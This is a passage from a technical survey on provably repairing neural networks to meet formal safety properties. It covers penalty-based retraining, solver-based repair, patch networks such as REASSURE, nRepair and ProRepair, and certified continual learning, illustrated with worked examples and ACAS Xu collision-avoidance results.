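When the weight $\mu$ starts at 1 and is doubled repeatedly, the linear penalty meets the requirement at $\mu = 4$, but the quadratic penalty never does. The slope of the quadratic penalty shrinks to zero as the violation does, while the task loss still pulls $\theta$ down with a slope of 3. The linear penalty keeps its full slope up to the boundary. The quadratic penalty can meet the requirement if its target is set slightly higher. With a target of 3.1, any $\mu$ of 30 or more brings $\theta$ to at least 3.

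The threshold of 3 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the task loss rises as the requirement tightens. Raising the requirement from 3 to 3.1 increases the task loss by about 0.3. A linear penalty with a weight below the multiplier leaves part of the violation in place because removing it would increase the task loss more than it would reduce the penalty.

The penalty weight needed to preserve an old fix can change when a new counterexample arrives. In the earlier two-weight example, the old counterexample requires $w_1 \ge 1$ and the new one requires $-0.6w_1 + 0.8w_2 \ge 1$. If the task loss is half the squared distance from (0, 0), the old requirement alone needs a penalty weight of at least 1. When both requirements apply, each needs a weight of at least 2.5.

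| Weight on old | Weight on new | Network weights | Old margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.8, 1.6) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | (0.68, 1.76) | −0.32 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The old counterexample's weight of 2 was twice what was needed to repair the old violation, but it is too small once the loss includes the new counterexample. Raising only the new counterexample's weight then repairs the new violation but makes the old one worse. So keeping an old counterexample in the loss at a fixed weight doesn't prevent regression.

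Setting a huge penalty weight from the start causes a different problem, because a single step can overshoot the requirement. In the one-weight example, if $\mu$ is 1,000 and the step size is 0.01, one step from just below 3 takes $\theta$ to about 13, where the task loss is 84 instead of 4.5. The penalty is zero there, so only the task loss moves $\theta$, and bringing it back below 3 takes about 146 more steps. If training stops before then, the requirement holds but the network has lost far more accuracy than necessary.

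Increasing a penalty's weight doesn't help where small parameter changes leave the margin unchanged. Suppose the network computes $\text{ReLU}(\theta - x)$ and must output at least 1 at $x = 2$. At $\theta = 1$ the neuron is off, so small changes to $\theta$ leave the output at zero, and the penalty's gradient is zero whatever its weight. Setting $\theta = 3$ would satisfy the requirement, but the gradient gives no direction towards it. Boetius and colleagues point out that gradient-based repair fails for this reason on one of the networks they use to show that the repair loop may never end.

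### How SpecRepair raises the weights

SpecRepair gets its counterexamples from a global search over the input set. In *DeepOpt*, Bauer-Marquart, Leue and Schilling (2021) describe a version of this search that ignores how far the margin falls below −0.001, because any counterexample proves a violation. But they found that searching for the worst violation led to more successful repairs.

The retraining step takes the task's data and a list of counterexamples $x_1, \dots, x_v$:

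1. It gives every counterexample a penalty weight $\mu_i$ of 1.
2. It trains the network on the penalised loss
$$J(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{v} \mu_i \max\bigl(0, -m(x_i, \theta)\bigr).$$
3. It runs the network on every counterexample in the list and doubles the weight of each one that still fails.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the whole list passes.

The penalty is linear, so a finite weight can be enough to enforce a requirement. With separate weights, the algorithm can increase the penalty only where needed. In the two-weight example, the algorithm passes through (1, 1) and (2, 2) and stops at (4, 4), where both requirements hold.

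The algorithm minimises a weighted loss, but its stopping rule turns the counterexamples into constraints. It returns a network only when every listed input passes, however accurate the network is otherwise. It may never return one, because training can get stuck in a poor local minimum or a flat region.

Boetius and colleagues later used the same method with a starting weight of 1/16 and a required margin of 0.0001 instead of zero. They recommend matching the starting weight to the size of the violation to preserve more of the network's performance, which is consistent with the overshooting problem described above. The required margin protects against rounding errors but is far too small to offset the changes from a typical later repair.

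The algorithm protects old fixes only if its input list includes old counterexamples, and the SpecRepair paper doesn't make clear whether it does. The paper's overview mentions only the counterexamples from the latest step, while the algorithm takes a list as input. Boetius and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SpecRepair, impose one constraint for every counterexample found so far and use SpecRepair's retraining to satisfy these constraints. This suggests that the later implementation keeps all counterexamples, but the original experiments may not have. If the original tool passed on only the newest counterexamples, the doubling rule did not protect older ones.

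### The ACAS Xu comparison

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues compared SpecRepair with three other tools on ACAS Xu, with a limit of three hours per repair. One of these tools, DL2 (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), translates a logical requirement into a loss that is zero exactly when the requirement holds. A condition $a \le b$ becomes $\max(0, a - b)$, "and" becomes a sum, and "or" becomes a product. Accuracy in the table is agreement with the unrepaired network on randomly sampled inputs.

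| Tool | Repaired | Failed | Undecided | Timed out | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – |

The paper gives the number of cases as 36 in some places and 35 in others. Its detailed list has 36 cases, 33 of which concern only property 2. The outcomes for the first three tools also add up to 36, but those for minimal modification, the solver-based method of Goldberger and colleagues, add up to 35.

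Each median covers only the networks that the tool repaired, so DL2's covers just three. SpecRepair repaired the same three. It kept more of the original advice than DL2 on two of them (98.7% against 93.4%, and 99.4% against 96.0%) but only 14.5% on the third, where DL2 kept 89.5%. The comparison between SpecRepair and nRepair is more reliable, because both repaired 24 of the same networks and SpecRepair had the higher accuracy on 23.

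SpecRepair and DL2 differ in several ways besides the use of constraints, so constraints may not explain SpecRepair's lead. DL2 used one fixed weight in each run. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and reported the best result. These weights aren't directly comparable with SpecRepair's because the two losses have different scales. In the earlier invented example, clear of conflict scored 20 and the turns scored 15, 18, 11 and 12. SpecRepair's penalty for this violation is 2. If the property is written for DL2 as four alternatives joined by "or", the loss is 5 × 2 × 9 × 8 = 720.

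DL2 also has a built-in task loss designed for choosing a class, whereas the ACAS Xu networks produce scores. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues suggest that this mismatch contributed to DL2's failures, as did running for a set number of iterations instead of stopping when the violations were gone. The task loss cannot be the whole explanation, because DL2 repaired no networks when they gave it a more suitable one.

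The ranking is less clear on images. On handwritten digits, SpecRepair repaired all 100 cases and DL2 only 10. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues attribute this to DL2's search for counterexamples, which worked poorly on a network trained to resist such searches. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, DL2 repaired all 100 cases and SpecRepair 88, so a fixed loss weight can work reliably on some tasks. SpecRepair had the higher median accuracy there, 69.6% against 61.8%. Both were above the unrepaired network's 58.6%, presumably because retraining also continued its ordinary training.

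The difference from nRepair is even weaker evidence about penalties, because nRepair does not change the original network's weights. It preserves only the choice of advisory, not the scores, and its median score error was 1,996, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. nRepair was also much faster, at about 10 seconds per repair.

SpecRepair's failures may also have had little to do with the penalty. It repaired 28 of the 33 property 2 cases, but Boetius and colleagues later repaired all 34 networks in their set with the same type of penalty. They credit the improvement to better interaction with the verifier. None of these experiments is a fair test of constraints against loss terms, which would keep the search, task loss and verifier the same and change only the rule for setting the weights.

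### Solving for the weights directly

A solver can treat the network's weights as unknowns and the requirements as conditions they must meet. In principle, it doesn't even need a list of counterexamples. Cohen and Stricman (2022), in *Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, ask for new weights $\theta'$ that satisfy the entire property at once:

$$\exists\, \theta' \;\; \forall x \in X : \; N_{\theta'}(x) \in Y.$$

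If a solver finds such weights, it has also proved the repair correct. Finding them is harder than verification, which only determines whether a violating input exists for fixed weights, because even checking a proposed $\theta'$ requires solving the verification problem. The repair problem is in the complexity class $\Sigma_2$, one level above NP.

The formula also contains products of unknowns, because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and both can vary. Solvers can handle such products, but the method that Cohen and Stricman describe takes time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables in the worst case. For scale, $2^{2^n}$ is already about 4 billion at $n = 5$. Their approach changes only a few of the weights and keeps the decisions as similar as possible to the original. It works for networks with up to a few hundred parameters, while an ACAS Xu network has about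 13,000.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method from 2021 avoids the products by fixing the inputs and changing only one layer. Take the network $-\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ from earlier, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the changes to its two output weights. Suppose the output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at $x = 0.5$, and between −0.2 and 0 at $x = 1.5$. The neurons' values at these inputs are known numbers, so the conditions are

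$$-1 \le -0.5 + 0.5\delta_1 \le -0.8, \qquad -0.2 \le -1 + 1.5\delta_1 + 0.5\delta_2 \le 0.$$

Minimising $|\delta_1| + |\delta_2|$ under these conditions is a linear programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently even with thousands of unknowns. The answer is $\delta_1 = -0.6$ and $\delta_2 = 3.4$. Both conditions now hold exactly, but the output at $x = 2$, which neither covers, rises from −1 to 1.2.

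For an earlier layer, changing the weights can switch neurons on or off, and the output is then no longer linear in the change. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore split the network into two copies. One copy keeps the old weights and determines which neurons are on, and the other uses the new weights to compute the values. The earlier repair changed the second neuron's $x - 1$ to $2x - 1$, so the neuron began switching on at $x = 0.5$. In the split network it still switches on at $x = 1$, so outputs below that point stay the same. But the output jumps from −1 to 0 at $x = 1$, where the original network was continuous.

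This method can handle a finite list of inputs of any dimension, so it could serve as the retraining step in a repair loop. To prove a property over a whole region, it must split the region into pieces on which the network is linear and impose the conditions at the corners of each piece. That version works only for regions with one or two dimensions, which is why Bauer-Marquart and colleagues left the method out of their comparison.

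*Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a second copy. Its method can change several layers of the original network. It adds conditions that make the network linear over each region under repair, so a convex requirement that holds at the region's corners also holds everywhere inside. The solving time is polynomial in the size of this problem, including the number of corners. A box over the five ACAS Xu inputs has 32 corners, but a box over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has $2^{784}$. The extra conditions can also do harm in a large region, since a network that is linear across all of property 2's input set would lose most of its variation there. Dividing the region into smaller pieces first reduces this loss but adds more constraints.

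### Constraining each update

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) applies constraints to the individual steps of ordinary training. The method keeps a small memory of examples from each earlier task. Before each update, it computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on the new data and the gradient $g_k$ of the average loss on each earlier task's memory. If every inner product $g \cdot g_k$ is nonnegative, the update goes ahead, because to first order it raises none of the old losses. Otherwise, the method replaces $g$ with the nearest vector that meets the conditions:

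$$\min_{\tilde g} \; \tfrac12 \|\tilde g - g\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \;\text{ for every earlier task } k.$$

The same idea works with margins. In the two-weight example, the old repair ends at (1, 0). The direction that raises the new margin fastest is (−0.6, 0.8), which lowers the old margin at a rate of 0.6. The nearest direction that doesn't lower the old margin is (0, 0.8). It raises the new margin at a rate of 0.64 instead of 1, so the repair takes longer, but it leads straight to (1, 2), where both requirements hold.

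The method constrains the average loss for each task, so one stored counterexample can start to fail while others improve enough to compensate. Giving every counterexample its own constraint would prevent this, but it would require one extra gradient per counterexample. With 1,000 stored counterexamples, those gradients would contain 13 million numbers per update for an ACAS Xu network and 8 trillion for a language model with 8 billion weights.

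As in the earlier examples, the first-order condition can miss neurons that switch on during a step, and momentum added after the correction can make the update violate the condition. Checking the stored counterexamples after each update would catch both problems. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured average accuracy on image-classification tasks, so their experiments don't show how often a single stored input would have failed.

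### What hard constraints cost

Exact solving can take too long even when it only has to cover a finite list of counterexamples. Minimal modification, which works from such a list, ran out of time in all 35 ACAS Xu cases. Penalty retraining is much faster. In one breakdown of SpecRepair's running time on these networks, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues report median times of 13 seconds for removing counterexamples and 265 seconds for verification. (The breakdown totals about 300 seconds, but their main results give 573.) With verification taking most of the time, removing counterexamples faster would hardly shorten the repair.

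Constraints also force the network to meet each requirement, however much accuracy it loses. In the one-weight example, meeting the requirement fully raises the task loss from 0 to 4.5, whereas training with a linear penalty of weight 1 stops at a task loss of 0.5 and leaves a violation of 2. Some solvers report the multiplier for each constraint, which identifies the counterexamples that reduce accuracy the most. A large multiplier may be a reason to check whether the property is stricter than it needs to be, and it is better to decide this openly than through the choice of a loss weight.

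The other risk is that no weights satisfy all the constraints. For example, $w \ge 1$ and $w \le -0.5$ are incompatible. With a task loss of $w^2/2$ and equal linear penalties, the two violations add up to 1.5 anywhere between −0.5 and 1, so the task loss alone decides the result. Training ends at $w = 0$, where both requirements fail, and doubling both penalty weights ten times doesn't change this. A user would see a loss that has stopped improving, which could equally mean a poor learning rate or too little training.

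A linear-programming solver can prove that this pair is impossible by adding $w \ge 1$ to $-w \ge 0.5$, which gives $0 \ge 1.5$. Given a longer list of constraints, it can also isolate a small subset that cannot all hold. Each constraint in the subset corresponds to a particular counterexample, so an engineer can see which requirements conflict and where.

In the database-index experiment, Boetius and colleagues used an exact solver that reports infeasibility only when no repair exists, apart from a tiny safety margin. The 28 models it failed to repair under the stricter error limit were therefore impossible to repair. SpecRepair also failed on those 28, but its results don't distinguish them from the repairable models it failed to repair.

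SpecRepair may have missed some repairs because of its training settings. Boetius and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-13}$ for 150 iterations, on models with inputs of up to a million. If they didn't rescale these inputs, steps that small could change the slope of each line but would leave its intercept almost fixed.

For deep networks, an infeasible result usually rules out only the kind of repair that was attempted. Suppose the network $-\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ must output at least −0.2 at $x = 0.25$ and between −1 and −0.8 at $x = 0.5$. Only the first neuron is active at these inputs, so changing its output weight can only scale both outputs by the same factor, and a linear programme for the output layer is infeasible. Replacing $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with $\text{ReLU}(2.4x - 0.4)$, which changes only the first layer, gives −0.2 and −0.8 and meets both requirements. The next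 step after an infeasible result in one layer is therefore to try another layer before concluding that the properties conflict. With Tao and colleagues' method, the added conditions that keep each region linear could also be the cause, and smaller regions might make the same repair possible.

Gradient episodic memory never becomes infeasible, because an update of zero always satisfies its constraints. For the incompatible pair, training stalls at $w = 1$, with the old requirement satisfied and the new one still violated. This is safer than a compromise that breaks both, but unlike an infeasible linear programme, it doesn't prove that the requirements are incompatible. The update can also be zero when they are compatible but the only route to a joint solution passes through weights that break the old requirement.

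## Can a repair be confined to the inputs it is meant to fix?

Constrained training updates still change weights that every input uses. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, instead leaves those weights unchanged and adds a small patch network, which outputs a correction for the faulty inputs and zero almost everywhere else. The repaired network's output is the original output plus the patch's.

### Building a patch

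Given a faulty input, REASSURE finds which of the ReLU network's linear regions contains it. Linear conditions $a_i x \le b_i$ define this region, $A$, and each condition keeps one neuron either on or off.

The correction is a linear function $p(x) = cx + d$. A linear programme chooses $c$ and $d$ so that the corrected output is permitted throughout $A$ and the largest correction is as small as possible. Adding $p$ to the output everywhere would alter inputs far from $A$, so a support network switches it off:

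$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(b_i - a_i x) - n + 1\Bigr), \qquad r(z) = \text{ReLU}(\gamma z + 1) - \text{ReLU}(\gamma z).$$

Here $n$ is the number of conditions. Each $r$ is 1 if the input meets the condition and 0 if it misses by $1/\gamma$ or more, with a straight line in between. So $g$ is 1 throughout $A$ and falls to 0 within a narrow strip around it. The patch combines the two parts:

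$$h(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(p(x) + K g(x) - K\bigr) - \text{ReLU}\bigl(-p(x) + K g(x) - K\bigr),$$

where $K$ is at least as large as any correction $p$ can make. Inside $A$, this equals $p(x)$. Where $g$ is 0, both terms vanish.

On inputs from 0 to 2, the earlier network $-\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ has a slope of −1 below $x = 1$ and a constant output of −1 from $x = 1$ to 2. If a property requires an output of at least −0.8 from $x = 1$ to 2, the smallest correction is to add a constant 0.2 there. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how abruptly this correction fades below $x = 1$.

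| $\gamma$ | Patch starts to act at | Slope of the output in the strip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 199 |

Suppose a second property requires an output of at most −0.9 for $x$ from 0.95 to 0.99. The original network satisfies it. With $\gamma = 10$, the patch raises the output at 0.99 from −0.99 to −0.81, which is a regression. Any $\gamma$ of 55 or more avoids it. The border has to be steeper when the protected inputs are closer to the patched region, so if the second property's input set reached 0.999, $\gamma$ would have to be at least 505.

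### What Fu and Li prove

Their limited side-effect theorem states that, for a given property and patch, there is a number $\Gamma$ such that whenever $\gamma \ge \Gamma$, linear regions that don't touch $A$ keep exactly the same outputs. Under the same condition, regions that touch $A$ and already satisfied the property still satisfy it, although their outputs may change.

A narrow enough strip reaches none of the distant regions, because there are finitely many of them and each is some distance from $A$. In a neighbouring region, the strip creates new pieces on which the repaired network is linear. At each corner of a piece, the patch either acts fully, which gives a permitted output, or is zero, which leaves the old permitted output. If the set of permitted outputs is convex, the outputs on the rest of the piece are permitted too.

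As a corollary, patching a new region does not make a previously patched region incorrect. The earlier region is correct once patched, so the theorem protects it from the next patch like any other correct region.

These results depend on several conditions:

- The network must be continuous and piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are.
- The property's input set must consist of whole linear regions, and its output set must be convex. Property 2 of ACAS Xu fails the second requirement, because it is enough for any one of the four turns to score at least as high as clear of conflict. A user would have to decide in advance which turn that should be.
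- The theorem covers one property at a time. If a neighbouring region is subject to a different property, nothing in the construction keeps the outputs at the shared border within that property's output set.
- $\gamma$ must be at least $\Gamma$, but the theorem only shows that $\Gamma$ exists. Fu and Li leave a usable lower bound to future work. Each patch also adds narrow new regions to the network, so a later patch may need a larger $\gamma$ than an earlier one.

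When two faulty regions share a border, adding their patches would correct the border twice. REASSURE instead applies the first region's correction to both regions, then adds the difference between the two corrections on the second. The term for each region also includes the support networks of all later regions, so finding a new neighbouring faulty region requires reassembling the combined patch, although the individual parts can be reused.

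The proof also has a gap when a network has several outputs, because it assumes their corrections all reach zero at the same point, when the smaller ones reach zero first. Suppose a network outputs $y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $y_2 = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ for $x$ from 0 to 2, and the property requires $2y_1 \le y_2 \le 0$. Inputs up to 1 give (0, 0) and satisfy it, while inputs above 1 violate it. One of the smallest possible corrections is a constant (−1, −2). Halfway through the strip below $x = 1$, this correction has faded to (0, −1), so the output is also (0, −1), which violates $2y_1 \le y_2$. The strip has such a halfway point for every value of $\gamma$, so increasing $\gamma$ doesn't help. Another correction of the same maximum size is zero at $x = 1$ and has no side effect, but the linear programme's objective does not favour it. The theorem therefore needs either an extra condition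 on the correction or a check of the border by a verifier.

### Side effects in the experiments

Fu and Li tested repairs for side effects on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs. One of its networks had 87 faulty linear regions under a property that requires "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. They measured the damage on 79 regions that satisfied the mirror-image property for intruders from the right. The table gives the percentage of these regions that became incorrect after repair, with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method applied to either the first hidden layer or the last layer.

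| Faulty regions repaired | REASSURE | Sotoudeh and Thakur, first | Sotoudeh and Thakur, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 20 | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| 50 | 0% | 8% | 66% |
| 87 | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Repairing all 87 regions with REASSURE reduced accuracy on the training data from 97.9% to 97.8%. Changing the first layer reduced it to 85.6%.

This is good evidence that REASSURE does not change behaviour on distant inputs. Because the two properties' input sets do not touch, it provides little evidence about nearby inputs, where the theorem is harder to prove.

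REASSURE repaired up to 100 misclassified test images of handwritten digits, which raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the 100 repaired images account for the whole gain. Fine-tuning on the same 100 images reduced accuracy to 81.9%. REASSURE also removed all 100 of Goldberger and colleagues' watermarks while accuracy stayed at 96.8%, whereas their minimal weight changes had left accuracy near 5%.

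### Sending faulty inputs to a separate copy

*Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) confines repairs more simply. Its tool, nRepair, tries to prove the property over the property's whole input set. If the proof fails, nRepair splits the set in two and tries again on each part. When it cannot split a part any further, it finds a counterexample there and makes a modified copy of the network, adjusting the neurons that contribute most to the violation. It accepts the copy only after verifying the property over the whole part. When the network is in use, a gate sends inputs in a repaired part to the corresponding copy and all other inputs to the original network.

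Repairs to separate parts cannot interfere with each other, however each copy is changed. Outputs for inputs outside the property's input set stay exactly the same, even without a large $\gamma$. However, the gate uses the first copy on its list that covers an input. If repairs for two properties produced copies covering the same inputs, as could happen with properties 1 and 2 of ACAS Xu, the later copy would have no effect on those inputs.

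nRepair split the input sets of 36 ACAS Xu cases so that each had between 2 and 22 parts to repair. On average, it repaired 98.46% of them, which meant a complete repair in 32 of the 36 cases. In the other four, one or two parts remained faulty, and Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when an input falls in one of them.

They also report that the repaired networks gave the same advice as the originals on 97.51% of inputs sampled from the property's input set, excluding inputs where the originals violated the property. On the other 2.5%, the repair changed advice that already satisfied the property.

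A modification that is harmless behind a gate can greatly reduce accuracy when it applies to every input. Dong and colleagues also took copies of networks, each repaired around a single image, and ran them without the gate on an entire test set. On digits, the copies of the smallest network kept 98.7% of its accuracy on average, but those of the largest kept only 65.5%. On small colour photographs, the figures were 85.0% and 60.4%.

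### ProRepair changes the shared weights

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, describe their method, ProRepair, as region-wise. This means that it proves the property over a whole region of inputs, and doesn't mean that it confines the changes to that region. ProRepair divides the network into early and late layers and repeats the following steps:

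1. It estimates which input in each property's input set is the worst, and runs the network to check whether this is a real counterexample.
2. It looks for a small box of intermediate values that the late layers always map to a permitted output.
3. It trains the early layers to move the counterexample's intermediate values towards the centre of that box.
4. It tries to verify the property. Where this fails, it splits the input set in two and continues with the smaller parts.

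ProRepair keeps the late layers fixed but changes the early ones, which every input passes through, so a repair can change the output for any input. The list of counterexamples also starts empty in each round, so those from earlier rounds have no protection during training. However, ProRepair rechecks all the parts in every round and stops successfully only when it has proved them all. A listed property can therefore regress during a repair, but it holds once the repair finishes successfully.

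On ACAS Xu, Ma and colleagues' ProRepair repaired all 36 networks for property 2, each in under 21 seconds. The only other method in the comparison, Tao and colleagues' architecture-preserving method, repaired eight, but Boetius and colleagues had already repaired 34 networks and Yang and colleagues 35. The tasks may also differ, because Ma and colleagues define a property as a list of inequalities that must all hold, whereas property 2 requires only one of four to hold. They probably repaired a stricter version, which could explain why they count 36 violations when Katz and colleagues found 35.

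They report no measure of how repair affected the other advice on ACAS Xu, such as the grid comparison that Boetius and colleagues used. The count of 36 is not evidence that ProRepair preserved the rest of each network's behaviour well, though it may have done so.

For images, Ma and colleagues do measure accuracy on ordinary test data. In one set of experiments, they repaired 100 corrupted digits at a time, for each of 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and blur. These are the averages for one network:

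| Method | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 96.29% | 75.26% | – |
| REASSURE | 96.29% | 75.39% | 1,921 s |
| ProRepair | 95.60% | 88.08% | 1.6 s |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | 93.76% | 76.71% | 5.1 s |
| Tao and colleagues | 93.44% | 80.25% | 99.8 s |

REASSURE lost no accuracy but gained almost nothing on corrupted digits not used in the repair. For those with fog, accuracy stayed at 23.2%, while ProRepair raised it to 81.9%. Ma and colleagues compare REASSURE to a look-up table, which seems fair for images, since a repair that changes nothing outside a region cannot correct similar mistakes there.

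When ProRepair repaired networks with backdoors (hidden patterns that trigger a wrong answer), the average loss of accuracy was below 2 percentage points, but one network fell from 75.5% to 70.6%. The averages also don't show how many individual answers went from right to wrong.

In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) train a separate patch for the neighbourhood of each faulty image and prove that it works throughout that neighbourhood. For inputs outside all the neighbourhoods, a heuristic chooses which patches to add, so that similar images may benefit too. The patches leave the original weights unchanged, but they change outputs outside the neighbourhoods, where the proof does not apply.

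### The cost of accumulating patches

Each REASSURE patch makes the network larger. On HCAS, a patch added 66 parameters on average to a network of about 3,000. Together, the 87 patches added about 5,700, nearly twice the size of the original network. For images, Fu and Li can attach the patch to a later layer, which has fewer values than the input. On a network with about 60 million parameters, this added 500,000 on average, while patches from the input layer would have needed about 500 million. But a patch at a later layer can affect any input that produces similar values there, so its effect is no longer confined in the input space. After 50 such repairs, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%.

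The number of faulty regions can be a greater obstacle than the size of each patch. REASSURE's running time is polynomial in that number, but a property over a large input set may have a great many faulty regions, and each patch repairs only one. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, call patching promising but doubt that it will scale to inputs with many dimensions for this reason. (Chi and colleagues give a different reason, that REASSURE needs every corner of a region, but Fu and Li's paper includes a formulation that avoids listing them.)

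Steep borders can also cause problems when the network is in use. In the one-input example with $\gamma = 100$, a sensor error of 0.01 near the border can change the output by 0.19, compared with 0.01 before the repair. nRepair's output can jump at a border without any transition. Majd and colleagues reject Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair method for a prosthetic ankle controller because it makes the network discontinuous, and the same objection would apply to nRepair.

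A steep border requires large weights, which can themselves cause problems. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes a related approach, in which a language model edits a small network's weights directly. It reports that these edits removed all 16 detected flaws and left accuracy on a uniform pool of requests at 99.995% or higher. In a different check, however, the accuracy of one repair with weights of 50,000 fell to 78.5%. Fine-tuning also made a median of 32 correct decisions wrong per run, with a maximum of 2,538.

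A repair can be easier when it is allowed to change a larger region. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a new obstacle appears and the proof that a controller avoids danger needs repair. On two benchmarks, repair succeeded within 15 seconds when the region was the default size or 80% of it, but failed at 60%.

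Later training can also undo a patch. Suppose someone retrains the original network in the one-input example, and its output between 1 and 2 falls from −1 to −1.1. The patch still adds 0.2, so the repaired output becomes −0.9 and violates the property again. Retraining may also move the border of the faulty region, but the patch stays where it was. REASSURE's corollary guarantees that later patches won't undo an earlier one, but it doesn't cover changes to the underlying network.

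Training the patch along with the network is unlikely to solve this. Moving the patch's border changes the output only within the narrow strip, where few training examples fall and the gradients grow with $\gamma$. The safer course is to freeze the original network and keep adding patches, or to remove all the patches, retrain, and repair the new network. Retraining the original does not change nRepair's copies, because they are separate networks, but the copies also don't benefit from any improvement. After retraining, the parts of the input set that relied on the original network would need new proofs.

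## Can a proven property survive further training?

A proof that a network satisfies a property applies only to the weights that the verifier checked. The property may still hold after further training, but the old proof no longer shows it. There are two ways to keep the guarantee. One is to save the proof, train the network, and then repair any part of the proof that no longer holds. The other is to prove the property in advance for a whole region of weights and keep the weights inside that region during training.

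### A certificate for every layer

Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, attach a certificate to each proven property. A certificate is a chain of constraints $\phi_0, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_k$, one for the input and one for the output of each layer. If $f_l$ is the function that layer $l$ computes, the chain must satisfy

$$\phi_l(z) \Rightarrow \phi_{l+1}(f_l(z)) \;\text{ for every layer } l, \qquad \phi_k(y) \Rightarrow y \in Y.$$

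The first constraint, $\phi_0$, describes the property's input set. The others are usually intervals, one for each neuron.

Suppose a network computes $h = \text{ReLU}(ax)$ and then $y = 2 - ch$, and the property requires $y \ge 0$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. With $a = c = 1$, a certificate is

$$x \in [0, 1] \;\Rightarrow\; h \in [0, 1] \;\Rightarrow\; y \in [1, 2].$$

Each link involves only one layer, so it is much easier to check than the whole network. A broken certificate does not mean the property is violated. For example, if training changes $a$ to 1.3 and $c$ to 1.2, $h$ can reach 1.3 and the first link breaks. But the lowest output is now 2 − 1.56 = 0.44, so the property still holds, and a new certificate with $h \in [0, 1.3]$ proves it.

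Pham and Sun's method, certified continual learning, uses the certificates in three ways during retraining:

1. It samples a few inputs uniformly from each property's input set, labels them with the old network's answers, and adds them to the new training data. This is a form of replay that needs none of the original data.
2. It adds a penalty to the loss when a training input from a property's input set pushes a neuron outside its certified interval.
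3. After each pass through the data, it checks the certificates link by link. If a link has broken, it tries to prove the property afresh. If that fails, it changes the network's biases to restore the certificate, a step called clipping.

Only the checks and proofs in step 3 provide a guarantee. The samples and the penalty make the checks more likely to succeed.

### Property 3 after retraining for property 10

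Property 3 of ACAS Xu covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, directly ahead and approaching, and forbids the advice "clear of conflict". Property 10 covers a distant intruder and requires that advice. The input sets don't overlap, so the properties are compatible, but training on samples for property 10 pushes the network towards the answer that property 3 forbids.

Pham and Sun trained their own ACAS Xu networks, in which the highest score is the advice. Their certificates came from DeepPoly, a fast, incomplete verifier that bounds the neurons layer by layer. For one network, the certificate bounded the clear-of-conflict score between −3.35 and 1.75 and the weak-right score between 2.04 and 2.39. Weak right therefore always scored at least 0.288 higher, which proved property 3.

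Retraining broke the property in this network, and re-verification failed. Clipping then tried to bring the five scores back into their certified intervals. Each score is $w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ holds the previous layer's outputs. For a certified interval from $\ell$ to $u$, the bias must satisfy

$$\ell - \min_z (w \cdot z) \;\le\; b \;\le\; u - \max_z (w \cdot z).$$

| Score | Certified interval | Bias must be at least | Bias must be at most |
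|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −3.35 to 1.75 | −0.13 | −1.14 |
| Weak left | −5.66 to −4.75 | 0.62 | −2.43 |
| Weak right | 2.04 to 2.39 | 1.34 | −0.05 |
| Strong left | 0.45 to 1.93 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Strong right | 1.19 to 4.26 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

No bias meets both limits in any row, because changing a bias shifts the range of a score without narrowing it, and all five ranges are wider than their certified intervals. Retraining may not be the only reason they are wider. DeepPoly tracks how neurons vary together, while this calculation lets each one vary separately, so the link-by-link check could reject even the original network.

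However, the certificate was stricter than the property. Property 3 only needs one score to stay above clear of conflict, so weak right can go higher or clear of conflict lower without violating it. Pham and Sun find such looser limits automatically with Craig interpolation, a technique from logic that looks for a weaker condition that still implies the desired conclusion. They doubled the upper limit for weak right to 4.77 and the lower limit for clear of conflict to −6.70. The clear-of-conflict bias could then range from −3.48 to −1.14, and the weak-right bias from 1.34 to 2.34.

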